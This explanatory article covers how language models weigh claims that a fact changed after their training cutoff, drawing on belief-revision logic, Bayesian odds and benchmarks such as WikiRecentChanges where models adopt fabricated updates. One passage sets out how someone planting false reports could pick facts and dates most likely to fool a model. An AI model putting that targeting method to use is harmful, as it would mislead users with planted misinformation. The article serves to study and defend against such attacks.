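# Claims that a fact has recently changed, and how they override what a language model knows

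## What is a claim that a fact has changed, and why can a model not rule it out?

A change claim is a statement that something a language model learned was once true but no longer is. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know about the world from text their developers collected up to a certain date. Facts can change after that date, so an article from last month can contradict a model and be right, but anyone can invent an article of the same form. A true change claim is a genuine update, and a made-up one is a fabricated update.

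Suppose a model has learned that the baseball player Juan Soto plays for the San Diego Padres and was born in Santo Domingo. One document reports that he has joined the New York Mets, and another gives his birthplace as Havana. Both contradict what the model learned. Because players change teams, the Mets report can be true even if everything the model learned was correct at the time, whereas the Havana document can be true only if the model was wrong all along. These examples, a real team change and an invented birthplace, come from *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026), which presents a test set built around this contrast.

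### Memory, cutoff and context

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), without being given a document. A model that replies "Santo Domingo" when asked only where Soto was born is using parametric knowledge, and the reply is its closed-book answer. The weights may contain more than the closed-book answer shows. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) documents cases in four models where the weights contained both an older and a newer version of a fact, and the model answered with the older one. Putting a date before the question made the model give the newer version in 61–81% of those cases.

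The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a cutoff of January 2026, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5* page, so the model lacked more than four months of events at release. Anthropic will not retire it before June 2027, when the gap will be nearly a year and a half. Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes the date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable from the date its training data ends. The two dates are the same for Fable 5 but can differ for other models, and a model may lack reliable information about either.

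The context is the text a model receives when it answers: the user's words, any documents, and the results of tools such as a search engine. A user can add an article about Soto's move to the context by pasting it in. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program automatically fetches documents relevant to the question, such as recent sports pages about Soto, and adds them to the context before the model answers.

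A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the context and the model's parametric knowledge, such as when a model that learned "Padres" is given the Mets article. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, also apply the term to disagreements among documents and contradictions within the weights. They review RAG as one remedy for outdated knowledge and observe that it makes conflicts inevitable, because it supplies new text without changing the weights.

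The survey attributes conflicts between context and memory to either temporal misalignment, where the world has changed since training, or misinformation, which Xu and colleagues associate particularly with facts that do not vary over time. A fabricated update fits neither description well, because it is misinformation about a fact that does vary, and it looks like ordinary temporal misalignment. Wallat and colleagues remark that models need vigilance against misinformation and adaptability to real change, and that telling the two apart remains a key challenge. The difference lies in how the text came about, which a model usually cannot observe from the text itself.

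### Three messages a document can carry

A document that differs from what a model learned may be correcting an old mistake, reporting a change, or describing something the model never learned about.

| Message | What it amounts to | Example | What happens to the model's memory if the message is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "You were wrong" | Soto's birthplace is Havana | The old belief was false at every date |
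| Change claim | "You were right, but it has changed" | Soto has joined the Mets | The old belief stays true of the past and fails for the present |
| New-event claim | "Something new happened that you never heard of" | Soto won an award last month | Every old belief can stay |

A change claim overrides a model's answer about the present but not its answers about the past. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, asked models which team the basketball player LeBron James played for in 2014, and no later transfer can change that answer. The answer to "Which team does James play for?" changes with each transfer, while the answer to "Which teams has James played for?" must include both the old team and the new one. A model that handles a change claim well therefore revises its present-tense answer and keeps the dated ones, whereas after a correction it would have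 to revise them all.

A new-event claim overrides nothing, because it concerns something the model had no information about. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 System Prompt* (2026), the standing instructions that Anthropic places before each conversation with that model, contains a real example. It includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two newer models on 12 June 2026, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. According to the prompt, Claude knows of these events "only from this notice", because they happened after its training data ended. The model therefore had no earlier answer about the suspension for the notice to replace.

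Whether a sentence overrides a model's knowledge or fills a gap in it depends on what the model has already learned. "Soto has joined the Mets" overrides the knowledge of a model that learned he plays for the Padres, but fills a gap for a model that never learned about Soto.

Researchers have drawn these distinctions differently. *ConflictBank* (2024), a test set of conflicting passages, separates misinformation from change over time but has no separate type for events that are simply new. The distinction between changed and new facts is central to *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024). It compares versions of Wikipedia and its database Wikidata from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024, and sorts facts into "stable", "evolved" (established earlier and since changed) and "uncharted" (new after the cutoff). When given a sentence containing the right answer, Llama-3.1-8B, a small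 model, answered 86.9% of the stable questions correctly, 83.5% of the uncharted ones and 75.2% of the evolved ones.

So the model did about eight points worse where it might have an old answer to displace than where the fact was new. When Tang and colleagues also gave credit for outdated answers, the score on evolved facts rose to 83.5%, level with the uncharted facts, which suggests that the old belief was interfering. The comparison is imperfect because the groups contain different questions, and the pages behind the evolved facts drew almost 80% more views on average.

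Tang and colleagues call a fact stable if it happened not to change between their snapshots, so the club of an athlete who stayed at the same one throughout counts. Wallat and colleagues objected to this and chose kinds of fact that seldom or never change. Their sense is more useful here, so a stable fact is of a kind that does not change, like a birthplace, and a mutable fact is of a kind that does, like an athlete's team.

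Many experiments mix change claims with new-event claims. Wallat and colleagues' set of 2,350 "updated" facts, for example, includes 850 team memberships and 448 official positions, where a new value will often replace an old one. But about a fifth of the set consists of 441 awards and 38 significant events, and an award in 2025 does not cancel an award in 2023. An acceptance rate over the whole set therefore averages over two tasks, and the new-event task may well be easier because there is no old answer to replace.

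One way to distinguish overriding a belief from filling a gap is to ask the model the question first without the passage. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) did this for each question and model, and called an item "known" if the model got it right. This shows when a passage has displaced a correct answer. It is less useful for facts that have changed, because a model that gives last year's answer is grouped as "unknown" with models that guessed or declined to answer. To establish that a claim of change overrode a belief, an experimenter has to check that the model gave the old value when asked without the passage. From here on, "overriding" means displacing an answer that the model would otherwise have given, and "filling a gap" means supplying an answer where it had none.

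### Why memory cannot refute a change claim

A model's evidence that Soto plays for the Padres is text written before its training cutoff, such as match reports and team lists. The training data would contain the same text whether he stayed with the Padres or left a month after the cutoff, so this evidence cannot favor either possibility.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, puts this exactly. Write E for everything in the training data, and take it as settled that Soto was a Padre at the cutoff. Then

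P(changed | E) / P(unchanged | E) = [P(E | changed) / P(E | unchanged)] × [P(changed) / P(unchanged)]

The first factor on the right compares how probable the training data would be with and without a later change, and it equals 1. This leaves only the general chance that a player changes teams over the period in question. How much that chance should affect trust in a document is a separate question. The strength of the model's memory does not affect the result. Ten thousand match reports can make it certain that Soto was a Padre at the cutoff, but they provide no evidence about whether he left afterwards.

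The same factor is far from 1 for the birthplace, because texts that place Soto's birth in Santo Domingo would be much rarer if he had been born in Havana. So the model's memory is evidence against the document, though that memory could still be wrong.

The argument applies only to changes that would have happened after the cutoff. If a document dates Soto's move to several years earlier, the absence of any trace in the training data counts against the claim, because a famous player's transfer would have left some. An invented document can avoid this problem by using a date after the cutoff. Wallat and colleagues had a language model write false passages for their test set, and one passage has Soto joining the Padres in a trade in early 2025. All but one of the models they tested had a cutoff before 2025.

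The first factor isn't always exactly 1, either. Training data includes text about the future, such as long contracts and announced retirements, which gives a model reason to expect some later changes more than others. A long contract, for example, suggests that a player will stay, though players under contract still get traded. Wallat and colleagues suspect that advance announcements, along with lucky guesses, explain why models could answer some questions about 2025 without a document. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with a cutoff of June 2024, got 11.5% of the updated facts and 57.0% of the stable ones right without a document.

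General knowledge can also make a claim hard to believe. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers wanted false claims that a model could not check against specific memories. They dropped 12 of 20 candidate events because the model already knew about them, then asked it to judge false claims about the other eight and to name its basis. The model cited general knowledge for 122 of the 240 false claims in the final set, a resemblance to familiar conspiracy theories for 9, and a recalled fact for 1. It reported no reliable basis for the other 108. These counts depend on how the researchers selected the claims and on the model's own account of its reasons, so they are not a rate for false claims in general. They do show that a claim about an unknown event can still give a model grounds for doubt when it clashes with how the world works, as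 does the claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips. A report that Soto has joined the Chicago White Sox, the false team in Wallat and colleagues' example, does not clash with general knowledge in this way.

Memory cannot confirm a change claim either, but a model can treat a lack of conflicting information as support for one. Wallat and colleagues show the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, which also has a June 2024 cutoff, about a passage placing the footballer Adriano Grimaldi at 1. FC Nürnberg in 2025. The model wrote that it had no data on 2025 and that the passage might be correct. It then gave the passage's answer, citing as one reason that it had no conflicting information. But a model with that cutoff would have no conflicting information from 2025 whether the passage was true or false.

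The argument supports an instruction in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), which tells the model not to confirm or deny claims about events after its cutoff if it cannot verify them by searching. The prompt states that Claude "often can't know either way" about such events.

### The two errors

A model given a change claim can accept a fabricated update, for example by answering "White Sox" because of an invented report. This is a form of false adoption, which means giving the wrong answer that a false passage supports. The model can instead reject a genuine update, for example by answering "Padres" even though its context contains a true article about the Mets. It can also abstain, by declining to answer or replying that the answer cannot be known. Abstaining avoids repeating a falsehood, but if the document is true, the user misses an available answer.

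A remedy has to be judged both on how often the model rejects genuine updates and on how often it accepts fabricated ones, because a model can avoid the first error by believing every document and the second by ignoring every document. Lai and Huang paired each question with a true passage and a false one, and tested a prompt that asks the model to check the passage and then treat it as the main basis for its answer. On events after the cutoff, the prompt cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adoption of false answers from 71.6% to 60.9%, but it also cut accuracy on the true passages from 71.6% to 56.0%. Of the 247 responses that stopped repeating the false answer, 243 became abstentions and only four became correct answers. The model had become more reluctant to answer, with little sign that it had become better at telling true passages from false ones.

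A prompt can cause opposite failures on the same question. Lai and Huang asked OpenAI's o4-mini which caucus the US representatives Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021. Under an ordinary prompt, the model correctly answered "America First Caucus" whether the passage it received was true or false. Under the checking prompt, it abstained when the passage was true and gave the planted answer, "Freedom First Caucus", when the passage was false. The checking prompt caused both failures on 195 of the 877 questions about events before the cutoff that o4-mini had answered correctly with both passages under the ordinary prompt.

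## When is it right to believe the newer source?

A model cannot use its memory to refute a claim that something changed after its training cutoff, but the claim may still be false. How far to trust it depends on how often facts of that kind change and how often false reports of a change appear. A model that accepts the claim also has to decide what else to conclude from it, a problem logicians worked on long before language models existed.

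### Revision and update

Belief revision means changing beliefs after learning more about a world that has stayed the same, while belief update means changing them because the world has changed. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) set out rules for rational revision in *On the logic of theory change*. The guiding principle of their theory, known as AGM, is to accept the new statement and otherwise change as little as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes AGM as the dominant theory. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* that the AGM rules need drastic modification when the world changes.

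Their best-known example concerns a dimly lit room with a table, a book and a magazine. Aravanis (2021) works through it in *Relevance in Belief Update*. An observer at the door can see that exactly one of the two objects is on the table, but not which one. The other is on the floor. The observer then learns that the book is on the floor.

Suppose an observer knows that, of a book and a magazine, one is on a table and the other is on the floor, and then hears that the book is on the floor. If nothing has moved and someone has simply looked, the magazine must be on the table. This reasoning is called revision. But suppose a robot was sent in to put the book on the floor if it wasn't already there. If the book started on the table, both objects are now on the floor. If it started on the floor, the magazine is still on the table. The observer should therefore stay undecided about the magazine,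 and this reasoning is called update. If the observer applied the revision rules after the robot's visit, they would conclude that the magazine is on the table, although it may have been on the floor all along.

*Belief Update Revisited* (Lang, 2007) showed that formal update suits an action whose effect is known in advance, like the robot's, and not an observation that something has changed, like an article about Juan Soto's transfer. In one of its examples, Alice heads the computer science lab and Bob heads the math lab on Monday. On Tuesday we learn that one of them has resigned, and on Wednesday that Charles now heads the math lab. The natural conclusion is that Bob resigned and Alice is still in her post. Most update rules don't support the conclusion about Alice, because they update each possibility separately and never use later news to rule out an earlier one. *A knowledge based framework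 for belief change part II* (1994) had already shown that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update rests on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

Lang's solution is to put a date on every belief and then revise. A model's beliefs would then include that Soto was a Padre at the cutoff, along with an assumption that players tend to stay with their teams. News that he is now a Met contradicts only the assumption, so the belief about the cutoff survives. A claim that he was born in Havana would contradict the belief about his birthplace, which holds for every date.

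Neither theory helps a model decide whether the article about the Mets is true. Bonanno (2024) explains in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* that logicians usually present both as responses to entirely reliable information. Lang's example also assumes that heads of labs tend to keep their jobs, but gives no figure for how long. To decide whether to believe a change claim, a model needs such a figure and another for how often reports are false.

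### The odds that a change claim is true

Write c for the chance that a fact has changed since the cutoff. Write t for the chance that a model meets this report if the fact has changed, and f for the chance that it meets the report if the fact has not. The training data leaves the odds of a change at c/(1−c), and by Bayes' rule, meeting the report multiplies them by t/f:

odds that the claim is true = c·t / ((1−c)·f)

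The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. All values of c, t and f in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula behaves.

| Assumed case | c | t | f | Odds (true : false) | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A player's team, ordinary reporting | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 21 : 1 | about 95% |
| A stable fact, ordinary reporting | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 : 20 | about 5% |
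| A player's team, someone planting reports | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 : 7 | about 42% |

Counting cases gives the same results. Suppose 300 of 1,000 players have changed teams, and the model sees a report of the change for half of them, which makes 150 true reports. The other 700 have stayed, and the model sees a false report for 1% of them, which makes seven. So 150 of the 157 reports are true. If someone plants false reports about 30% of the players who stayed, there are 210 false reports and still 150 true ones. For 10,000 stable facts, there are about five true reports of a change and 100 false ones.

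A person's birthplace cannot change, but the city can get a new name, and a c of 0.001 allows for such cases.

The formula treats "changed" as a single possibility, whereas a real report names a particular new team. If each of the 29 other Major League Baseball teams is equally likely to be Soto's new team in a real move and to be named in a false report, accounting for this lowers the chance in the first row of the table only to 94%. The drop is small because the low chance that he joined any particular team is nearly canceled by the low chance that a false report would name that team. It comes from cases in which he did move, but to a different team from the one in the report.

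Only the ratio of t to f matters, so an outlet's report of a transfer can be excellent evidence even if the outlet misses half of all transfers, provided it seldom invents them. At the first row's ratio of 50 to 1, a claim is more likely true than false once c exceeds about 2%. For most mutable facts, c exceeds 2% soon after a model's cutoff.

### How long facts last

The chance of a change grows with the time since the cutoff. The simplest assumption is that a fact is equally likely to change on any day, whatever its age. If such facts change at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that one survives y years unchanged is e^(−r·y), and so

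c = 1 − e^(−r·y)

If r = 0.25, or one change every four years on average, c is 22% after one year, 39% after two and 53% after three. The one-year figure is below 25% because some facts change more than once in a year. The value of c reaches 2% after a month and the table's 30% after about 17 months, which is roughly the gap Claude Fable 5 will have at its earliest possible retirement.

In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, an early attempt to predict when stored facts go out of date, Zhang and Choi (2023) examined 322 real search questions whose answers depend on the date. Between 2018 and 2021, 157 of the answers changed. Assuming a constant rate, that is 0.22 changes per question per year, close to the assumed 0.25. But the set contains only questions whose answers had already changed at least once, so it probably overstates the rate for mutable facts in general.

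Zhang and Choi trained a model to predict how long a statement would stay true, and used the predictions to lower the confidence of question-answering systems built on 2018 data. In one of these systems, which answered from memory, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.13. When the predicted chance of a change was at least 50%, they replaced this system's answer with one that a second system looked up in a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. The combination got 20.5% of the questions right, compared with 17.4% from memory alone and 19.6% from always using the newer copy, and it used the newer copy for fewer than half of the questions. These systems were weak by current standards and the gains were small, but they suggest that even a rough estimate of c can help decide when to look for newer information.

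*HALO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later used the same exponential formula. It gave each fact in databases of dated facts a half-life, the time in which the fact's validity falls by half, and discarded facts that had decayed too far. Five forecasting methods all predicted better with the filtered data, though sometimes only slightly. The best half-life was around 80 days in one database and around 160 in another, whereas a rate of 0.25 a year implies a half-life of about 2.8 years. A single rate for all mutable facts would therefore be badly wrong for many of them.

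The rate at which a fact changes may also depend on how long it has already lasted. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, tracked statements through the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and found that the longer a statement had stood, the less likely it was to be replaced. Karhade's curves have a shape parameter, where 1 means a constant rate and values below 1 mean a rate that falls with age. For Wikipedia, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.70. With an illustrative shape of 0.5 and time scale of four years, a player who has just joined a team has a 39% chance of leaving within a year, and one who has been there for nine years has an 8% chance. With the ordinary reporting assumed earlier, a report of a move would still be 97% likely to be true for the newcomer and 81% for the veteran.

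Karhade's data includes rewording as well as changes in the world, so its lifetimes are too short to use directly as estimates of c. For example, the opening sentence of an article lasted a median of 43 days, though the facts in it rarely change that fast.

Careers show a similar pattern with fewer problems of wording. In *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) observed that footballers tend to change teams every year early in their careers and every three or four years later on. Cristiano Ronaldo, for example, spent one year at Sporting CP, six at Manchester United and nine at Real Madrid. Facts that change on a schedule follow a different pattern. The chance that a country's president has changed jumps after an election, which a smooth curve misses, so a model given the election date can make a better estimate than the formula.

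### When someone wants to be believed

For most mutable facts, it is correct to defer to a newer report under ordinary conditions. A model that kept its own answer in the first case of the table would be wrong about 21 times for every time it was right. The decision also depends on how much harm each error does. If repeating a falsehood is ten times as bad as withholding a true update, a model should adopt the claim only when the odds that it is true exceed 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. The ordinary report of a transfer still meets this threshold.

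A liar can use the same reasoning to choose which facts to lie about. If reports are planted at the rate in the table, a reader who can't tell a false claim from a real one should give a claim about a player's new team a 42% chance of being true, and a claim that a stable fact has changed less than a 0.2% chance. Someone who wants a model to repeat a false claim is therefore most likely to succeed with a fact that often changes, a date after the model's cutoff and a new value that many people expect. For example, a rumor that a star is about to join a particular club provides all three.

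This makes f different in kind from c. How often players change teams does not depend on who is asking, but f can jump for a single question if someone has a reason to target it. A low rate of false reports across sports news is therefore weak evidence that reports about a particular club are true if its shares are the subject of a fraud. Liars also gain most from facts that change often, so f is likely to be highest where c is high. In the example, planting makes a report more likely false than true once f exceeds about 21%.

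Further reports help only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose a model reads two reports of a transfer, each with the ordinary values of t and f, from journalists who checked separately. The ratio of 50 then applies twice, and the chance that the claim is true rises to 99.9%. If the second report is a copy of the first, it would have appeared whether the original was true or false, so it adds no evidence. Ten websites repeating one planted story leave the chance at 42%. Different names and wording do not establish independence, since one person can write under ten names and a program can produce ten versions of a text in seconds.

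The formula also affects how to interpret experiments. Lai and Huang's pairs of true and false passages, for example, fix the odds at one to one. A model that deferred to every passage in such a test would be wrong half the time, even if deferring usually gave it the right answer on ordinary news. If models often adopt false claims in a balanced test, that shows they are vulnerable to invented reports, but not that deference is a bad policy where such reports are rare. Whether it is a bad policy depends on the real value of f, which a balanced test does not measure.

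### Unknown rates and faulty memories

Nobody knows c or f for a particular claim, but an error in c by a factor of five seldom reverses the verdict on a mutable fact. When t is 50 times f, the claim has an 85% chance of being true if c is 0.1 and a 98% chance if c is 0.5. Easily obtained information can also narrow the range of c. Shrinivasan and Razniewski tried to predict which footballers changed teams between 2017 and 2020, using a test set in which half had done so. Using only a player's age, their classifier found 85% of the players who moved, and 71% of the players it picked out had moved.

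Models may even have an internal estimate of c. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of six models as they answered questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to pick out the facts that had changed since each model's cutoff. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, the probe scored the changed one higher 83–95% of the time, depending on the model. Methods that look for uncertainty or falsehood did about as well as chance. The question's wording alone does not explain the signal, because the same question triggered the probe in a model trained before the change but not in one trained after it.

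Elbadry and colleagues interpret the signal as marking whether a fact has changed. But a model's weights cannot record an event that happened after the training cutoff unless some later text got into the training data. A more modest reading is that the probe detects signs that a fact was liable to change, such as the type of post or how long someone had held it. The probe would then be a useful measure of c, but it could not confirm any particular change. Elbadry and colleagues also found that the signal is normally too weak to affect a model's answers, so its presence does not mean that models weigh change claims in this way.

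Not knowing f matters more. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.3 took the claim from about 95% likely to 42%, and a model that sees only the text of a report has little basis for estimating f, because models are poor at spotting invented reports. A model can still average over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that conditions are ordinary, with f at 0.01, and a 10% chance that someone is planting reports, with f at 0.3. The average f is 0.039, nearly four times the ordinary value, and the claim is 85% likely to be true. The odds have fallen from 21 to 1 to about 5 to 1, too low to pass the stricter test of 10 to 1. So whether a model should defer can depend on who would gain from the claim, even if nothing in the document looks wrong.

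Another objection is that the model may have learned a stable fact wrongly, so a document that contradicts it can be right even if the fact never changed. The 5% in the table covers only the chance of a change. The same formula covers this case if w, the chance that the model learned the fact wrongly, replaces c. For the birthplace of a star like Soto, w is tiny. For an obscure politician whom the training data mentions twice, it might be 10%, and with the ordinary values of t and f, a correction would then be 85% likely to be true. Unlike c, w falls as more texts in the training data agree on the fact.

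Corrections are common in practice. Shrinivasan and Razniewski inspected 200 changes made in 2020 to Premier League footballers' entries in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, taking 50 from each of four categories. Only 9% recorded something that had just happened in the world, while 62% were late additions of older information and 29% were corrections. Even among changes to a player's team, just 17% followed a real move. These are database edits, not disputes between a document and a model, but they show that a new value in a source often doesn't reflect a new event.

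A model can be right to accept a new value but wrong to infer that the fact changed. If a database now lists a different team for a player, he may have moved last month, or the old entry may have been wrong for years. Both possibilities support the new answer to "Which team does he play for?", but the model can keep its old answer about last season only if he moved recently. Unless the source gives a date for the move, the model has good reason to accept the new team as his current one, but less reason to be confident about where he played before.

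## Do models weigh whether a fact can change?

A report that Juan Soto has changed teams deserves more trust than an equally confident report that he was born in Havana, because a claim that a fact has changed is more likely to be true when facts of that kind change often. A model that applied this rule would be easier to mislead about mutable facts than about stable ones. Experiments on open-weight models show little sign of such a difference. The models' internal activity differs between facts that change and facts that don't, and some models mention this distinction in their reasoning, but it has little effect on which passages they follow.

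### Changed facts and stable facts

The most direct test is WikiRecentChanges, a set of questions built by Wallat and colleagues. From a copy of Wikidata dated 3 December 2025, they took facts of 27 changeable kinds that carried a date in 2025, such as a player joining a club. They report 2,380 changed facts in their text but 2,350 in their table of the kinds of fact. They added 2,381 facts of kinds they regarded as stable, including birthplaces, parents and native languages.

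Each fact came with a true passage and a false one, both a few sentences long. A language model, Qwen-3-14B, wrote the true passage by paraphrasing a Wikipedia article. For the false passage, it made up a plausible wrong answer, such as another team in the same league, and wrote a passage supporting it in an encyclopedic tone. Wallat and colleagues checked 50 passages of each type by hand, and all supported the intended answer. The false passages were nearly as predictable, word by word, as the true ones, so clumsy writing is unlikely to have revealed which were false.

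The eight models tested had between 4 billion and 117 billion weights and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The prompt instructed each model to judge whether to trust the passage, to consider what it already knew, and not to use the passage just because it was there. An instruction to follow the passage therefore can't explain high rates of false adoption.

Without a passage, the seven models with published scores answered 34–57% of the stable questions correctly and 4–12% of the changed ones. Low scores on changed facts are expected, since only the new answer counted as correct. With a passage, the models gave these answers:

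| Model | Changed fact, true passage: true answer | Changed fact, false passage: false answer | Stable fact, false passage: false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.0% | 91.9% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.9% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2% | 88.9% | 94.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 78.5% | 86.1% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 80.5% | 86.2% | 87.2% |
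| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 44.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7% | 60.6% | 57.8% |

All eight models accepted more than half of the genuine updates, which is broadly right, but a model that believed every passage would do the same. The stable facts are a better test, because a model that considered whether a fact can change would have rejected most of the false passages about them. Instead, the models adopted the false answer 57.8–95.1% of the time. Six of the eight were misled more often about stable facts than about changed ones, even though stable facts are less likely to change.

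Some of the "stable" facts can change. Just over a quarter of the questions in the set are about citizenship (281), political parties (234) or religion (135). But these questions can't account for all of the models' errors. Even if GPT-OSS-120B had adopted every false claim of those three kinds, it would still have adopted about 42% of the other false claims.

Wallat and colleagues separated the facts that each model had answered correctly without a passage from those it had not. GPT-OSS-120B adopted 43.0% of the false answers about stable facts it knew, compared with 77.4% for those it did not know. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 91.2% and 97.4%. They concluded that knowing the answer has little effect on whether a model accepts a passage, which fits the Gemma-3-4B results better than those for GPT-OSS-120B.

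The same breakdown gives weak evidence that mutability may play a small part. Among facts that a model had answered correctly by itself, all eight models adopted false answers more often for changed facts than for stable ones, by 0.3 to 14.2 points. But a correct closed-book answer about 2025 may be a lucky guess or come from an advance announcement, so the models may simply have been less confident in these answers than in stable facts such as birthplaces.

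### When the update is invented

A false passage about a changed fact is a fabricated update. Wallat and colleagues put their results for such passages in an appendix because, in the main text, they call the condition "confirmatory" and state that memory and passage agree. Their overview diagram contradicts this. Its example of a false passage places Soto at the Chicago White Sox, but in the paper's opening illustration, the model's remembered answer is the Padres. According to the diagram, a model can't reject the White Sox passage based on whether the fact can change, so it has to use other cues.

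A false passage can match a model's memory by coincidence. For example, the invented trade that sends Soto to the Padres would match an outdated model's memory. But such coincidences must have been rare, because Gemma-3-4B gave the false answer in 91.9% of these cases, while its answer matched its closed-book answer in only 8.2%.

The eight models adopted fabricated updates between 44.7% and 91.9% of the time. Six models gave the false answer after a false passage more often than they gave the true answer after a true one. This may be because of how Qwen-3-14B wrote the passages, not because invented updates are more persuasive. It wrote each false passage around a single answer but condensed each true one from an article that may have mentioned several awards or posts.

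GPT-OSS-20B adopted false claims least often, but it also accepted genuine updates least often. At least 39% of its answers after false passages, and at least 31% after true ones, did not match the true answer, the false answer or its own closed-book answer. Its caution therefore also led it to miss many correct answers. Judging whether a fact can change could not have solved this problem, because how often players change teams does not depend on whether a particular report is true or invented.

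### Telling a model the date

Wallat and colleagues tried two prompts to get six of the models to take into account whether a fact can change. All six were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The first prompt stated today's date and the model's knowledge cutoff. The second also asked the model to put special emphasis on whether the answer would change over time, and to accept or reject the passage on that basis.

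The biggest effect was on GPT-OSS-20B. The dates raised its acceptance of genuine updates from 51.5% to 63.8%, and the added request raised it to 71.6%. But its acceptance of fabricated updates also rose, from 44.7% to 54.0% and then to 68.9%. In GPT-OSS-120B, the two changes together raised acceptance of genuine updates from 63.7% to 74.5% and of fabricated ones from 60.6% to 74.1%. Qwen-3-8B and Phi-4-mini also became more likely to accept both kinds, while DeepSeek's model became less likely to accept either. With both changes, OLMo-3-7B accepted as many genuine updates as before and slightly fewer fabricated ones.

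A model that gave more weight to whether a fact can change should accept more reports of a new team, true or false, but fewer reports of a new birthplace. With both additions, however, false adoption on stable facts rose from 58.6% to 62.7% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 76.4% to 81.4% in Phi-4-mini, and fell by only 0.3 to 2.1 points in the other four models. The prompts made most of the models more likely to accept claims of change, but not noticeably better at distinguishing which kinds of claims to accept.

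Dates can also affect answers when the prompt contains no passage. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* documented cases where a model's weights held both an old and a new version of a fact. In those cases, telling the model to give the current, most up-to-date fact produced the newer answer only 15–42% of the time. Putting a date before the question worked better in every model. Because the newer answer was already in the weights, this result does not show that a date helps with changes after the training cutoff.

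### Recognizing change without acting on it

Under the ordinary prompt, the models' written reasoning usually didn't consider whether a fact could change. Wallat and colleagues had Qwen-3-14B read each model's reasoning and decide whether it used the fact's mutability to accept or reject the passage. Qwen's judgments agreed with a human judge's on 94% of a sample of 50. The models reasoned this way in at most 1.3% of cases about stable facts and 3–36% of cases about changed ones. Whether the passage was true made almost no difference. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, reasoned about mutability in 20.0% of cases with a true passage about a changed fact and 20.1% with a false one.

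The difference in results between stable and changed facts may partly come from dates in the passages. Passages about changed facts described events in 2025, and the judge's instructions counted reasoning about the knowledge cutoff as reasoning about whether a fact can change. A model could meet this criterion by noting that 2025 was after its cutoff, without considering how often players change teams.

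For two of the models, Wallat and colleagues split the process into three steps: detecting that the passage conflicts with memory, identifying whether the fact can change, and using that judgment to accept or reject the passage. Each column covers 1,000 answers.

| Step | Qwen-3-8B, stable fact, false passage | Qwen-3-8B, changed fact, true passage | GPT-OSS-120B, stable fact, false passage | GPT-OSS-120B, changed fact, true passage |
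|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a conflict | 16.8% | 10.2% | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| Considered whether the fact can change | 16.9% | 29.4% | 79.0% | 90.9% |
| Used that judgment | 3.1% | 25.3% | 3.5% | 62.9% |

The model had answered questions about half of the stable facts correctly without a passage, so at least 500 of the 1,000 false passages contradicted a correct answer it had given. Qwen-3-8B identified a conflict only 168 times. GPT-OSS-120B identified one 423 times and considered whether the fact could change 790 times, but it used that judgment only 35 times.

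Missing knowledge explains part of this failure. If a model never learned where someone was born, knowing that birthplaces are permanent gives it no reason to reject a claimed birthplace. But this applies only to the half of the stable facts that GPT-OSS-120B did not know, and the model considered whether a fact could change far less often than its correct memories would have allowed.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that small models fail to notice conflicts, whereas larger ones notice them but fail to act. This conclusion rests on one model of each size, from different developers, which is weak evidence for a rule about scale. It also fits GPT-OSS-120B better on stable facts than on changed ones. On changed facts, the model used mutability in 62.9% of cases. It noticed a conflict in only 19.6% of those cases, so it can use mutability without first noticing a conflict. For example, a model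 can accept a report that a player has changed teams because players often move, without recalling the player's old team.

When the prompt asked about change, Qwen-3-8B used mutability in 27.6% of cases with true passages about changed facts, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 60.6%. Under the ordinary prompt, the shares were 13.0% and 20.0%. The figures for the last step are close to those from the prompt about change, so the breakdown probably describes models that had been told to consider mutability. This makes their neglect of it on stable facts more striking.

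Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer. They also suggest that training data rarely connects how likely a fact is to change with which answer to choose. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

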